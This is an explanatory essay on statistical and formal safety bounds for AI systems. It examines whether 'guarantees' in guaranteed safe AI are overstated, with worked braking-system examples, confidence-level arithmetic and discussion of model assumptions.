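# Calling statistical bounds "guarantees": the risk of overstated assurance in AI safety

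## What does a statistical safety bound say?

A statistical safety bound is an upper limit on the probability that a system will fail. An assessor runs the system many times, often in simulation, counts the failures and calculates the limit at a confidence level such as 95%. Medicine has used such limits since at least the 1980s. Some researchers now propose to provide them, or mathematical proofs, for AI systems and to call the result a safety "guarantee". Critics object that the word invites more trust than the number justifies, which benefits whoever presents the system as safe. Defenders answer that an explicit limit, which outsiders can check, is still better than the usual mix of testing and expert judgement. Much of the disagreement is about what the number means, which fairly simple arithmetic can explain.

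### A world model that one can run

The best-known proposals are called guaranteed safe AI (GS AI). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, for instance that a car never touches the one in front. The verifier checks the AI system against the specification within the world model and produces a result that others can audit. That result may be a proof that violations never happen in the model, an upper limit on their probability, or an estimate that approaches the right value as computation grows. The paper ranks verifiers by the strength of these results. The heading "guaranteed safety by design" in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*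 (2025) is just as broad, covering both systems that are certain to meet their specification and systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability.

A world model can be a probabilistic program, meaning ordinary computer code that draws some values at random. For a self-driving car, the program might draw the weather, the width of the car ahead and the moment that car brakes, then pass the scene to a driving simulator. Scenic is a programming language made for this, and Dalrymple and colleagues name it as one way to model a car's surroundings. Each run of the program produces one drive, and over three thousand runs, rain and sudden stops occur about as often as the programmer's chosen distributions specify.

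### From runs to a limit

Statistical model checking uses such a program to estimate how often the system violates its specification. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, trace the method to papers by Younes and Simmons and by Hérault and colleagues. The older alternative works through every state that a model can reach, and realistic models have far too many. Sampling avoids this problem. Legay and Delahaye (2010) point out in *Statistical Model Checking* that the system only has to be executable, so the method can be used even on a neural network that nobody can interpret. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop supported by the US National Science Foundation, says that statistical verification suits uncertain systems better than formal proof does, but "can only provide probabilistic guarantees".

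*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) uses an automatic emergency braking system as its running example. A hypothetical regulator requires the vehicle to stay at least *x* metres behind the car in front in at least *y*% of cases, with confidence *z*. An assessor would then proceed as follows.

1. Fix the specification, so that every run ends in a verdict of "violation" or "no violation". The verdict has to arrive in finite time, which means that "never" becomes "never during the simulated drive".
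2. Fix the number of runs and the confidence level, before seeing any results.
3. Draw the runs independently of one another from the world model, with the AI system in control of the car.
4. Count the violations.
5. Calculate the highest violation probability that the count leaves plausible at the chosen confidence level.

The first step is easier for cars than for chatbots, but it is possible for software too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safety methods for agents that run on language models, gives the example of requiring that the probability of an agent accessing data without prior authentication be below 0.01. Only one of the surveyed studies worked with such probabilistic requirements.

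The second step matters because if an assessor keeps sampling until the limit looks good enough, the stated confidence level no longer holds. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) compare this to repeating an experiment until the result "looks right". They find the error in most earlier work on Markov decision processes, which are models where a decision-maker picks actions and chance determines the outcome. Some statistical methods allow assessors to check the results continuously as they sample, and Kueffner and colleagues supply several. The simple formulas below do not, so Vin and colleagues fix the number of tests in advance.

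Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by listing what they might do, without probabilities, and having the verifier check the specification against every item on the list. Legay and Delahaye warn that plain statistical model checking does not work on such models, because a simulator needs a distribution to draw from. The assessor must therefore either switch to more elaborate methods or assume how often pedestrians step into the road, in which case the final limit depends on that assumption about human behaviour.

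### Three thousand clean runs

Suppose the assessor has simulated 3,000 drives and seen no violation. The observed violation rate of zero is a poor estimate of the true probability, because a system that fails on average once in 10,000 drives would also complete 3,000 drives without a violation about three times in four.

Let $p$ be the true violation probability in the model. The chance of $n$ clean independent runs is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The exact upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance has fallen to $\alpha$, where $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level:

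$$p_{\max} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $n = 3{,}000$, the limit is 0.000998, or roughly one in a thousand. Any larger $p$ would have made a clean record less than 5% likely. The formula also gives the number of clean trials needed to reach a chosen limit. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials for 95% limits below 0.10, 0.01 and 0.001.

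The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large $n$ the 95% limit is close to $3/n$, a shortcut known as the "rule of three". The usual reference, which *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also cites, is Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero in a sample of more than 30. After 100 operations without a disaster, a surgeon can rule out only disaster rates above about 3% at 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, builds on the same result for AI safety tests. A perfect score on a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts rules out only harm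 rates above 0.57% at the same confidence level.

If violations do occur, the assessor needs the general version of the bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The upper limit is the value of $p$ at which the chance of seeing that many violations or fewer equals $\alpha$. One violation in 3,000 drives raises the 95% limit to about 0.0016, and two raise it to about 0.0021.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a different answer from the same clean record. For yes-or-no outcomes, it caps at $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ the probability that the observed frequency falls short of the true one by $\varepsilon$ or more. Setting the cap equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives an upper limit:

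$$p_{\max} = \hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed frequency of violations. For 3,000 runs with no violations, $\hat{p}$ is zero and the limit is about 0.022, roughly 22 times the exact limit.

| Runs, none with a violation | Exact 95% limit | Rule of three | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.095 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 300 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.071 |
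| 3,000 | 0.0010 | 0.001 | 0.022 |
| 30,000 | 0.00010 | 0.0001 | 0.0071 |

Both limits are correct. They differ because Hoeffding's inequality uses the same margin for chance whatever the true probability is, so the margin has to be wide enough for the worst case, $p = 1/2$. There, the frequency of violations over 3,000 runs has a standard deviation of about 0.009, compared with about 0.0006 for a system that fails once in a thousand runs. Only the exact formula takes this smaller spread into account. If the true probability were 0.022, the chance of 3,000 clean runs would be below one in $10^{29}$, far under the one in twenty allowed at the chosen confidence level. The table shows that the ratio between the limits also grows with the number of runs: ten times as many clean runs divide the exact limit by ten and Hoeffding's by only about three. An assessor using Hoeffding's inequality would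 need about 1.5 million clean runs to reach a limit of 0.001.

Budde and colleagues advise against using Hoeffding's bound to estimate probabilities, since it needs too many samples even where it does best. Estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs with this bound, against at most 9,701 with the exact method. Missing the stated confidence level is a worse fault than excess caution, and of the eight tools in their comparison that estimate probabilities from a fixed number of runs, three default to methods that can miss it. The textbook interval based on the normal curve can fail badly in this way. Its width depends on the observed frequency of violations, so after 3,000 runs without a violation, the interval has zero width and puts the upper limit on the violation probability at exactly zero.

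Vin and colleagues simulated a drone that has to fly along a wall in wind without coming too close to the wall or the ground. After eight hours of computation, they found with 99.9% confidence that the probability of a violation was at most 0.0019. Simulation alone would have given a bound of 0.0039 in the same time. Their bound was lower because proofs, combined with assumed specifications for the sensors and airframe, covered 53% of the scenes, which left all the simulation time for the rest. The result holds for the simulated drone, and Vin and colleagues leave the step to a real one for future work.

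Sampling alone takes many runs when the target failure rate is small. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that bounding the rate at one in a billion with 95% confidence takes about three billion runs without a failure. Proof can also reduce this number. If a proof rules out failure on all but a thousandth of the inputs, the failure rate on the rest only needs to be bounded at one in a million, which takes about three million failure-free runs drawn from that part.

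Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver's intervention, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. If each mile is treated as an independent trial, the confidence level for that claim is only 63%. "Probably" may be a fair word for 63%, but a safety certificate would need a higher level. At 95% confidence, the rule of three gives an upper limit of three failures per million miles, which is three times the rate they state.

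### What the 95% describes

A statistical safety bound contains two probabilities. The first is a limit on how often the system violates its specification, and the second is a confidence level, which describes how far one can rely on the method that produced the limit. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies controllers trained by trial and error, distinguishes both from the failure probability that a developer is willing to accept. Data cannot determine this third number, because it depends on the developer's tolerance for risk.

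For the same test results, a higher confidence level means a higher limit on the failure rate. The same 3,000 clean runs support a limit of 0.001 at 95% confidence, 0.0015 at 99% and 0.0023 at 99.9%. A developer who advertises "99.9% confidence" without stating the limit therefore tells the public nothing about how often the system fails.

A confidence level is defined in terms of repetition. According to Vin and colleagues, if someone applied the procedure many times, at least the stated share of the results would be correct. Suppose a thousand assessors each run 3,000 fresh simulations of the same system, whose true violation probability is 0.002, and each reports a 95% upper limit on that probability. On average, an assessor will see six violations. About 17 of the thousand will see none or only one and report a limit below 0.002, which is wrong. The others will see two or more and report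 a limit that is high enough. If the true probability were 0.0005 instead, every assessor would report a correct limit, because even zero violations give a limit of 0.000998. The procedure is therefore correct at least 95% of the time whatever the true probability is, and more often than that for many values.

The 95% is not the probability that this particular system is safe, although people commonly read it that way. Once an assessor has reported "below 0.001", the true value either lies below 0.001 or it doesn't, and imagining a thousand colleagues running the same test doesn't help determine which. Calculating the probability that the system is safe requires an estimate of how plausible a dangerous system was before the test. Kaur multiplies the prior odds of elevated risk by the ratio of the result's probability under elevated risk to its probability under acceptable risk, which gives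 the odds of elevated risk after the test.

In an invented example, a bad braking system fails in 0.002 of drives and a good one in 0.0001. A bad system has about a 0.25% chance of completing 3,000 drives without a failure, and a good one about 74%. If one system in ten is bad, a system that completes the test without a failure has a 0.04% chance of being bad. If 99 in 100 are bad, that chance is 25%. In both cases, the assessor reports the same result of no failures in 3,000 drives and a 95% upper limit of 0.001 on the failure rate.

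*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that choosing a cautious limit does not remove the need for prior odds, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Upper limits chosen for caution can backfire when used in a later prediction or decision. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly warns that when an analyst combines several limits from the rule of three, the result is more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies, and comparisons between options can become incoherent.

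The overall confidence level falls as more bounds are combined. If ten independent assessments each yield a 95% limit for a different hazard, the probability that all ten limits are correct is at least about 60%. Vin and colleagues account for this in their braking example, where two pieces of evidence, each at 99.9% confidence, give 99.8% confidence for the whole system.

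## In what sense is a statistical bound a guarantee?

In mathematics, a "guarantee" can be a theorem about how often a procedure errs, a bound that is certain to hold if a model's assumptions are true, or a proof that an estimate will converge to the true value as data accumulate. Outside mathematics, the word usually means that something will not fail, or that someone will pay compensation if it does. The 95% upper limit of 0.001 on the violation rate, calculated from the 3,000 simulated drives without a violation, is a guarantee in some of these senses but not others.

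### A theorem about the procedure

The exact formula behind the limit of 0.001 is proven to reach its confidence level whatever the true violation probability is. Budde and colleagues call such a method "sound", although it still occasionally gives a wrong result. Many common methods reach the stated level only on average over all possible values of the true probability, and for some values they err more often than that level allows.

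The theorem is as certain as any other in mathematics, but it describes a long series of assessments, and a regulator usually has just one. This can matter a lot in conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's single answer into a set of possible answers. Its users speak of a "coverage guarantee" that, at a level of 90%, the set will include the right answer with a probability of at least 90%, however bad the classifier is and however few labelled examples they used for calibration.

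In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tested this on images of nine types of colon tissue. They calibrated a classifier many times, each time on a fresh small set of images, and measured the coverage of each calibrated version. The average was above 90%, as the theorem requires. With only ten images per calibration, however, 19% of the versions had coverage below 85%. A hospital would probably calibrate once and use that version for all its patients, so a high average over many calibrations would not help if its own version had low coverage. Kladny and colleagues warn of an "unwarranted sense of safety".

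The 19% is close to the expected figure. With ten images and a target of 90%, the method sets its cut-off at the most difficult of the ten. Coverage falls below 85% only if all ten come from the easiest 85% of cases, which has a probability of $0.85^{10}$, or 19.7%. With 200 images, the chance of coverage below 85% is under 2%.

One can also give the braking system a guarantee of the conformal kind. The 3,000 test drives and the next drive after them make 3,001 independent drives. Each is equally likely to be the only one with a violation, so the probability that a system passes the test and then fails on the next drive is at most 1 in 3,001. This holds for any system, with no confidence level attached. But a system that fails on half of its drives satisfies the bound only because it would almost never pass the test. If it did pass by chance, it would still fail on half of its later drives.

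The 95% limit is more useful to a regulator who certifies a system once and then lets it drive for years, because it bounds that particular system's violation probability, with a stated risk of being wrong. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) proposes a similar change to conformal prediction. With 100 calibration examples, the classic theorem puts average coverage between 0.90 and 0.91, but a considerable share of individual predictors fall below 0.90. The proposed theorem gives a minimum coverage that any one predictor will exceed with a stated confidence.

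Even then, the limit applies to the average over all the situations in the test. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) cautions that coverage over all cases does not imply the same coverage within a subgroup. If 30 of the 3,000 drives took place in fog, having no violations in those drives only limits the violation probability in fog to 0.095.

### Certainty within a model

People who work on formal proofs use "sound" more strictly. A sound bound is never below the true failure probability in the model, and to get one, the verifier has to reason about all the model's possible runs instead of a sample. Suppose a proof shows that the car can get too close only if its sensor drops out on an icy road, and that combination has a probability of 0.0008 in the model. Then 0.0008 is a sound bound, and further simulation could not overturn it.

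The 3,000 clean drives cannot provide anything like this. A system with any violation probability below 1 could complete them by luck, so they rule out for certain only a system that fails on every drive. The assessor can lower the limit on that probability to 0.001 only by accepting a 5% risk of error. More drives or a higher limit can make that risk very small, but not zero.

### Right in the long run

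Asymptotic guarantees are weaker. For example, the law of large numbers implies that the share of drives with a violation will approach the true probability as the number of drives grows. After 3,000 drives without a violation, that share is zero, but the assessor can't use the law to work out how far zero is from the true probability.

A confidence level can be asymptotic, meaning that it holds only in the limit. One method that Budde and colleagues discuss recalculates the textbook interval after every run and stops when the interval is narrow enough. The share of correct results approaches the stated level as the required width shrinks towards zero, but it may be lower at any width an assessor would choose in practice. The textbook interval has a similar problem when the number of runs is fixed. If a system fails on average once in 2,000 drives, about 22% of assessors who each observe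 3,000 drives will see no failures, and the interval will give them an upper limit of zero. The method is then wrong at least 22% of the time, although its stated error rate is 5%. This is consistent with the theorem behind the interval, which describes only what happens as the number of runs grows without limit.

### No failures, or compensation for them

To a passenger, a car that is guaranteed safe is presumably one that doesn't crash. The 3,000 drives would not support this claim even if the simulator were perfect. The limit allows a violation probability of just under 0.001, at which a fleet making 10,000 drives a day would have about ten violations a day. A sound bound of 0.001 would allow this too. Only a proof that the probability is zero would rule out violations, and only for the modelled car, which may differ from the real one.

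A commercial guarantee is different again, because it promises compensation. A manufacturer can promise to pay for every collision without claiming that there will be none. It might use the statistical bound to decide how much money to set aside, since at a limit of 0.001, a million drives could produce about 1,000 violations. But it could make the same promise for a car it had never tested. And the 3,000 clean drives don't entitle an injured pedestrian to anything.

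### What GS AI counts as a guarantee

In their Definition 3.1, Dalrymple and colleagues set three conditions for a "quantitative safety guarantee".

- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a proof certificate, a probabilistic bound, an asymptotic guarantee "or other comparable assurance".
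- The world model covers all future effects that matter to the specification, and where feasible it errs on the side of including too much.

So the definition allows all three mathematical senses. It doesn't require that the real system never fail, and it has no provision for compensation. Dalrymple and colleagues are more demanding when they rank verifiers from 0 to 10.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
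|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc testing |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, comparable across systems |
| 3 | Test templates with randomly chosen details |
| 4 | An automated search for inputs that cause failures, guided by the system's responses |
| 5 | The same kind of search, guided by the system's internal states as well |
| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
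| 7 | The eventual coverage of Level 6 combined with the search of Level 5 |
| 8 | Level 7 plus a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8, 9 or 10. A purely asymptotic guarantee at Level 6 or 7 can therefore satisfy the paper's definition without being strong.

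The 3,000 drives are hard to classify. They look like Level 3, since the world model fills in the weather and traffic at random. But the exact formula also calculates how much failure the test could have missed, which Level 3 doesn't do and which resembles Level 8. The Level 8 formula, however, describes how much of the system's state space the verifier has covered, and 3,000 drives may cover almost none of it while still putting a useful limit on the violation probability. Level 8 also includes a deliberate search for failures. An assessor who does this is no longer drawing scenes at the rates in the world model, so the simple formula for clean runs doesn't apply.

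Level 9 is out of reach for a more basic reason. It requires the true probability to be no higher than the stated value, whereas a 95% limit may be too low in up to 5% of assessments. With the same 3,000 drives, reducing that risk of error to one in a million would raise the limit to 0.0046. I expect most engineers would worry about the simulator long before they worried about the remaining one-in-a-million risk, but the result would still not be a sound bound. A proof that the violation probability is at most 0.3 would qualify for Level 9, even though a bound that high would not reassure any passenger. The levels rank only how certain a result is, so a buyer also needs to know how low the number is.

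The formal definition in the paper's Appendix B is looser still. It defines a verifier as an algorithm that takes a world model and a policy (the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions) and returns a set of numbers between 0 and 1. The verifier "computes or estimates" the value that the specification gives to that pair, such as a violation probability. A footnote lets the verifier use random numbers, so sampling is allowed. However, no condition requires the returned set to contain the true value, either always or with a stated frequency. An assessor who saw no violations in 3,000 drives and returned an estimate of exactly zero would satisfy this definition, as would one who returned the range from 0 to 0.001. The main text sets a stricter standard, describing an upper bound as "reliable and sound".

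The same footnote covers verifiers that run indefinitely and produce increasingly accurate estimates. As printed, it requires each later set to contain the earlier ones. This is presumably a mistake, since better estimates should narrow the range. Ordinary sampling would not satisfy the corrected condition, that each later set lie within the earlier ones. For example, after 2,000 drives without a violation the 95% limit is 0.0015, and a single violation in the next 1,000 drives raises it to 0.0016.

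### A million miles

In their discussion of empirical testing, Dalrymple and colleagues say that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million. They offer this as the simplest kind of quantitative assessment, not as an example of GS AI, and limit it to the operating domain of the test. They also note that it could stop being true if other drivers became more aggressive around autonomous cars.

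The confidence level of 63% follows from the case of a car that fails exactly once in a million miles on average. Its chance of completing a million miles without a failure is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

More than a third of such cars would therefore pass the test. The test would have to last about three million miles to reduce that share to 5%, and 4.6 million to reduce it to 1%.

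"Probably" may also express a degree of belief, which depends on what one believed before the test. If all failure rates seemed equally plausible, the probability that the rate is below one in a million is again 63%. It is 84% with a prior proportional to one over the square root of the rate, which statisticians often use when they want to assume little.

A 63% confidence limit is as much a guarantee in the procedural sense as a 95% limit. Both have a proof, but the 63% procedure errs more often. Calling a limit "guaranteed" without giving the confidence level leaves out how often such limits are wrong.

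### Estimates and guarantees

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects to the word "guarantee". Engineers can calculate how likely a bridge or drone is to fail, usually from past results, and they call these numbers estimates. He would find GS AI much more reasonable if its advocates only wanted rough estimates of failure rates. In his view, most of them hope for proofs that complex AI systems in the physical world have a failure rate of 0%.

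Martinez Suñe replied that this description was unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose specifications can include probabilities of harm and whose approach requires a limit on the failure probability, not a rate of zero. Dickson answered that an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro hardly mentions probability, and that only near-certainty would be of interest for the most serious threats. His example was a DNA synthesis machine that produces a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time. He has a point when somebody is trying to cause the failure, because if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. But for a braking system that nobody is attacking, a limit of one in a thousand or one in a million can still help a regulator choose between two cars.

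Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the GS AI paper, answers Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann calls the choice between guarantees with 100% confidence and estimates with no guarantee a "false dichotomy", and lists three kinds of proof.

A Boolean proof establishes whether a statement is true. If it proves that two subsystems never operate at the same time, the probability that they do is zero in the model. A proof of a sound bound establishes that a probability is at most some number, such as a 1% chance that a component exceeds 15°C while it operates. The component may still exceed that temperature, but the bound is correct if the model is right. A proof of asymptotic convergence establishes that a computation would eventually reach a correct bound, and the current figure is only an estimate of that bound.

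Ammann accepts that one cannot trust the current figure in the last case, because the computation may have missed a region where failures occur. He argues, however, that the figure at least becomes steadily more trustworthy with more computation. Convergence alone does not ensure steady improvement. If a car fails once in 10,000 drives on average, an observed rate of zero after 3,000 drives is off by 0.0001. A failure on the next drive would raise the observed rate to 0.00033 and more than double the error.

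None of the three proofs describes a sampled bound. The 3,000 drives don't prove that violations never happen or that their probability is below 0.001. They do provide more than convergence, because the assessor can state a limit now and knows how often the method gets such limits wrong. Clopper and Pearson's method has a fourth kind of proof, which shows that a sampling procedure reports a correct limit at least a stated fraction of the time.

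Part of the confusion is that Dickson writes about a failure rate of 0% and Ammann responds about 100% confidence. The table shows how these quantities differ for the braking system.

| Result | Violation probability in the model | Risk that the stated result is wrong, if the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean proof of "never too close" | Zero | None |
| Sound bound | At most the stated value | None |
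| Asymptotic guarantee | Approaches the right value eventually | Unknown at any given time |
| 3,000 clean drives | At most 0.001 | At most 5%, over repeated assessments |

Ammann is right that there is plenty of room between certainty and a rough guess. Dickson's preferred word, "estimate", is also less specific, since it could equally describe the observed rate of zero, which has no stated margin of error. But his complaint about "guarantee" is fair for the 3,000 drives if readers take the word to be about the car. Statisticians already call the result an "upper confidence limit", a plainer name that at least leads readers to ask how much confidence.

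Some people close to GS AI are also uneasy about the name. In the discussion below Ammann's reply, one commenter who works on GS AI describes it as a few layers of protection among many, and adds that if others agree, the name is a "misnomer". Another, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, supports monitoring AI systems while they run but thinks it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". Monitoring would be pointless only if the guarantee were that the real system will not fail. If the guarantee is a proof about a model, monitoring is useful because a monitor can check whether the world still behaves as the model assumes and hand over to a more cautious controller when it doesn't.

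## How can a correct bound give a false picture of a real system's safety?

Suppose an assessor runs 3,000 simulated drives in which a braking system never violates its specification, and correctly reports that the probability of a violation in the simulator is below 0.001. The real car could still crash far more often than once in a thousand drives. The simulator might treat wet roads as dry, the specification might leave out collisions from behind, or customers might drive in weather that the test hardly sampled. The developer might also have run nineteen other tests and published only this one.

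### The assumptions between model and road

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) calls a property of a model an "abstract guarantee" and a claim about a real system in its real surroundings an "operational guarantee". The abstract guarantee implies the operational one only if certain assumptions hold, for instance that the real system encounters the same mix of conditions as in the data behind the model. If an assumption fails, the system may still be safe, but the calculation is no longer evidence that it is.

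Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on machines whose software controls physical parts, such as cars and drones. They gave each assumption one or more subject labels and grouped the labels into four categories. The table adds an example of each category for the braking system.

| Category | Share of labels | Example for the braking system |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The simulated car slows down like the real one |
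| External constraints | 19.0% | Drivers ahead never brake harder than a stated limit |
| Physical | 18.7% | The brakes respond within a tenth of a second |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | The camera detects every car within 100 metres |

Surprisingly few of the assumptions concern how well the sensors must work, even though a car that fails to detect the vehicle in front will hit it however good its brakes are. Li and colleagues suspect that many analyses take good sensing for granted. They cite one exception, a safety proof that holds only if no more than a stated number of measurements go missing in any window of a given length. An engineer can check that condition on a real car, which would be impossible if the developer had never written it down. Li and colleagues acknowledge that page limits may explain some of the missing assumptions. Their broad "abstraction" label may also have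 absorbed some assumptions about sensors.

Many of the safety guarantees in the survey also hold only for stated starting conditions. A proof for a car that starts 50 metres behind the next vehicle doesn't cover a lorry that cuts in 10 metres ahead.

### A small model error at every step

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the way model errors add up. Suppose that the model has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each of $n$ time steps. A system that provably meets its specification in the model will then meet it in the real world with a probability of at least

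$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001 and $n$ is 10,000, this comes to about 0.37. A simulator running at ten steps per second covers 10,000 steps in less than 17 minutes, so even a proof of perfect safety in the model supports only 37% assurance for one short drive. The remaining 63% is the probability that the model goes wrong somewhere, and the proof doesn't cover those cases. It is not the probability of a crash, since many model errors are harmless. To keep the assurance at 99.9% over the same drive, $\epsilon$ would have to be about one in ten million.

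The formula holds if the error probability stays below $\epsilon$ at every step, given that the model has been right so far. Knowing only the average error rate is not enough. With an average of 0.0001 per step, the worst case is that every drive contains exactly one error, at an unpredictable moment, and the assurance is zero. Clustered errors reduce the assurance much less. If the simulator has the wrong tyre friction throughout one drive in 10,000 and makes no errors in the others, the average is also 0.0001, but the assurance is 99.99%.

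One response is to verify the system for a short period and shut it down at the end unless it passes verification again. Over 100 steps, the formula gives 99%. But after a hundred such periods the assurance is back to 37%, unless the checks between periods catch errors in the model as well as in the system.

### The chance that the whole argument is flawed

A mistake can also affect every step of every drive. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they really give its probability on condition that their argument is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out. Let $f$ be the probability that the argument is flawed, $b$ the probability of disaster if it is sound and $h$ the probability of disaster if it is flawed. The full risk is then

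$$r = (1-f)\,b + f\,h$$

Suppose a developer shows that the probability of serious harm is at most one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the model behind this bound is flawed, and if it is, a 1% chance of harm. Then

$$r \approx 0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 1.01 \times 10^{-4}$$

The risk is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the bound, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer used more computing to reduce the bound to one in a billion, the risk would still be about one in ten thousand. The same two percentages raise the braking system's limit only from 0.001 to 0.0011. The correction therefore matters most for very small bounds, which sound the most reassuring.

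Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. They treat this as a minimum rate of serious flaws, because many never lead to a retraction. A 1% chance of a flaw in a complicated traffic simulation is therefore hardly pessimistic. The chance of harm given a flaw is much harder to estimate, and any figure for it is close to a guess. If it were 0.1% instead of 1%, the risk would be about 11 in a million, still eleven times the bound.

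Correcting a flaw can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but Ord and colleagues argue that when the estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. In one of their own examples, the correction lowered the estimate. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider began work in the United States, physicists put the risk that it would create a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even an error probability of one in 10,000 per step would mean a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap. The argument relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural cosmic rays, but nobody could have been around to observe an Earth that had not survived. Correcting for this lowered the bound to less than one in a trillion per year, but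 nobody could have known the flaw was harmless before someone found it.

A second argument can reduce the problem if it doesn't share the original's weaknesses. Two simulations with the same tyre model would share any flaw in that model. But if two arguments for the one-in-a-million bound are independent, and each has a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. The total risk then falls to about two in a million.

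### Models that err on the side of caution

Supporters of GS AI accept that every model is wrong somewhere. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that an inexact model can still support a true claim about safety, so long as it errs only on the side of caution. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 is right whether the real value is 20 or 49. Such a model, called a sound overapproximation, allows everything the real system might do, and possibly more. One way to build one is to list people's possible actions without assigning them probabilities.

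Suppose one car is following another, both travelling at 20 metres per second. The rear car's braking system reacts after half a second and then slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 35 metres to stop. In a model where the front car can brake at any rate up to the same maximum, the front car needs at least 25 metres, so a gap of 10 metres is provably enough to avoid contact. The proof doesn't depend on how often people brake hard, which is an advantage over sampling.

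But a car with better tyres might slow by 10 metres per second every second and stop in 20 metres, which makes the gap 5 metres too short. If the car ahead hits a parked lorry, it stops almost at once, and the gap has to be nearly 35 metres. The model could include this case too, but the car would then have to leave 35 metres free in city traffic. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives such excessive caution, along with the amount of computation needed, as a reason why proofs covering every scenario have not worked for complex systems such as self-driving cars.

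Widening the ranges in a model doesn't help if the model leaves something out. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb produced 15, because their model left out a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy. Even the top of their range was too low by almost a factor of two. Ord and colleagues conclude that choosing the most extreme values compatible with the data is not enough, and that an estimate also has to withstand errors in the theory, the model and the calculation.

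Ammann would also monitor the system while it runs. How much this helps depends on how much time there is to react. When the car ahead hits the lorry, the monitor may detect within milliseconds that the model was wrong, but with a 10-metre gap no controller can prevent the crash. A slow loss of grip as the road freezes leaves much more time. Suppose a monitor prevented nine in ten of the accidents that would otherwise follow from a flawed model. The risk would then fall from one in ten thousand to about 11 in a million, which is much lower but still well above the stated bound.

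Good performance is not enough to show that a model is cautious. Ammann's example of a useful simplification comes from a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot, which was trained in a simulation that represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot can beat most people, but Ammann concedes that the simplification has no certified error bound. The robot's wins show that the springs are accurate enough for table tennis, but not that their errors are all on the safe side.

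For physical parts, an engineer could try to prove that the model allows everything the laws of physics allow. Dalrymple and colleagues put this at Level 4 on a scale of world models from 0 to 5. They add that physics alone is not enough, because whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that we have to observe. An engineer also can't derive from physics how hard a nervous driver will brake.

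For drivers, the evidence has to come from real traffic. A single recording of a car that slows faster than the model allows would show that the model isn't cautious. If 3,000 recorded drives contain no behaviour outside the model, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.001 on the probability of such behaviour in any one drive. If the rest of the model is right and a proof excludes violations as long as other drivers behave as modelled, 0.001 is also the limit on the real car's violation probability. A sound bound of zero in the model therefore becomes a statistical bound on the road, and lowering it to one in a million would take about three million recorded drives, again with no behaviour outside the model.

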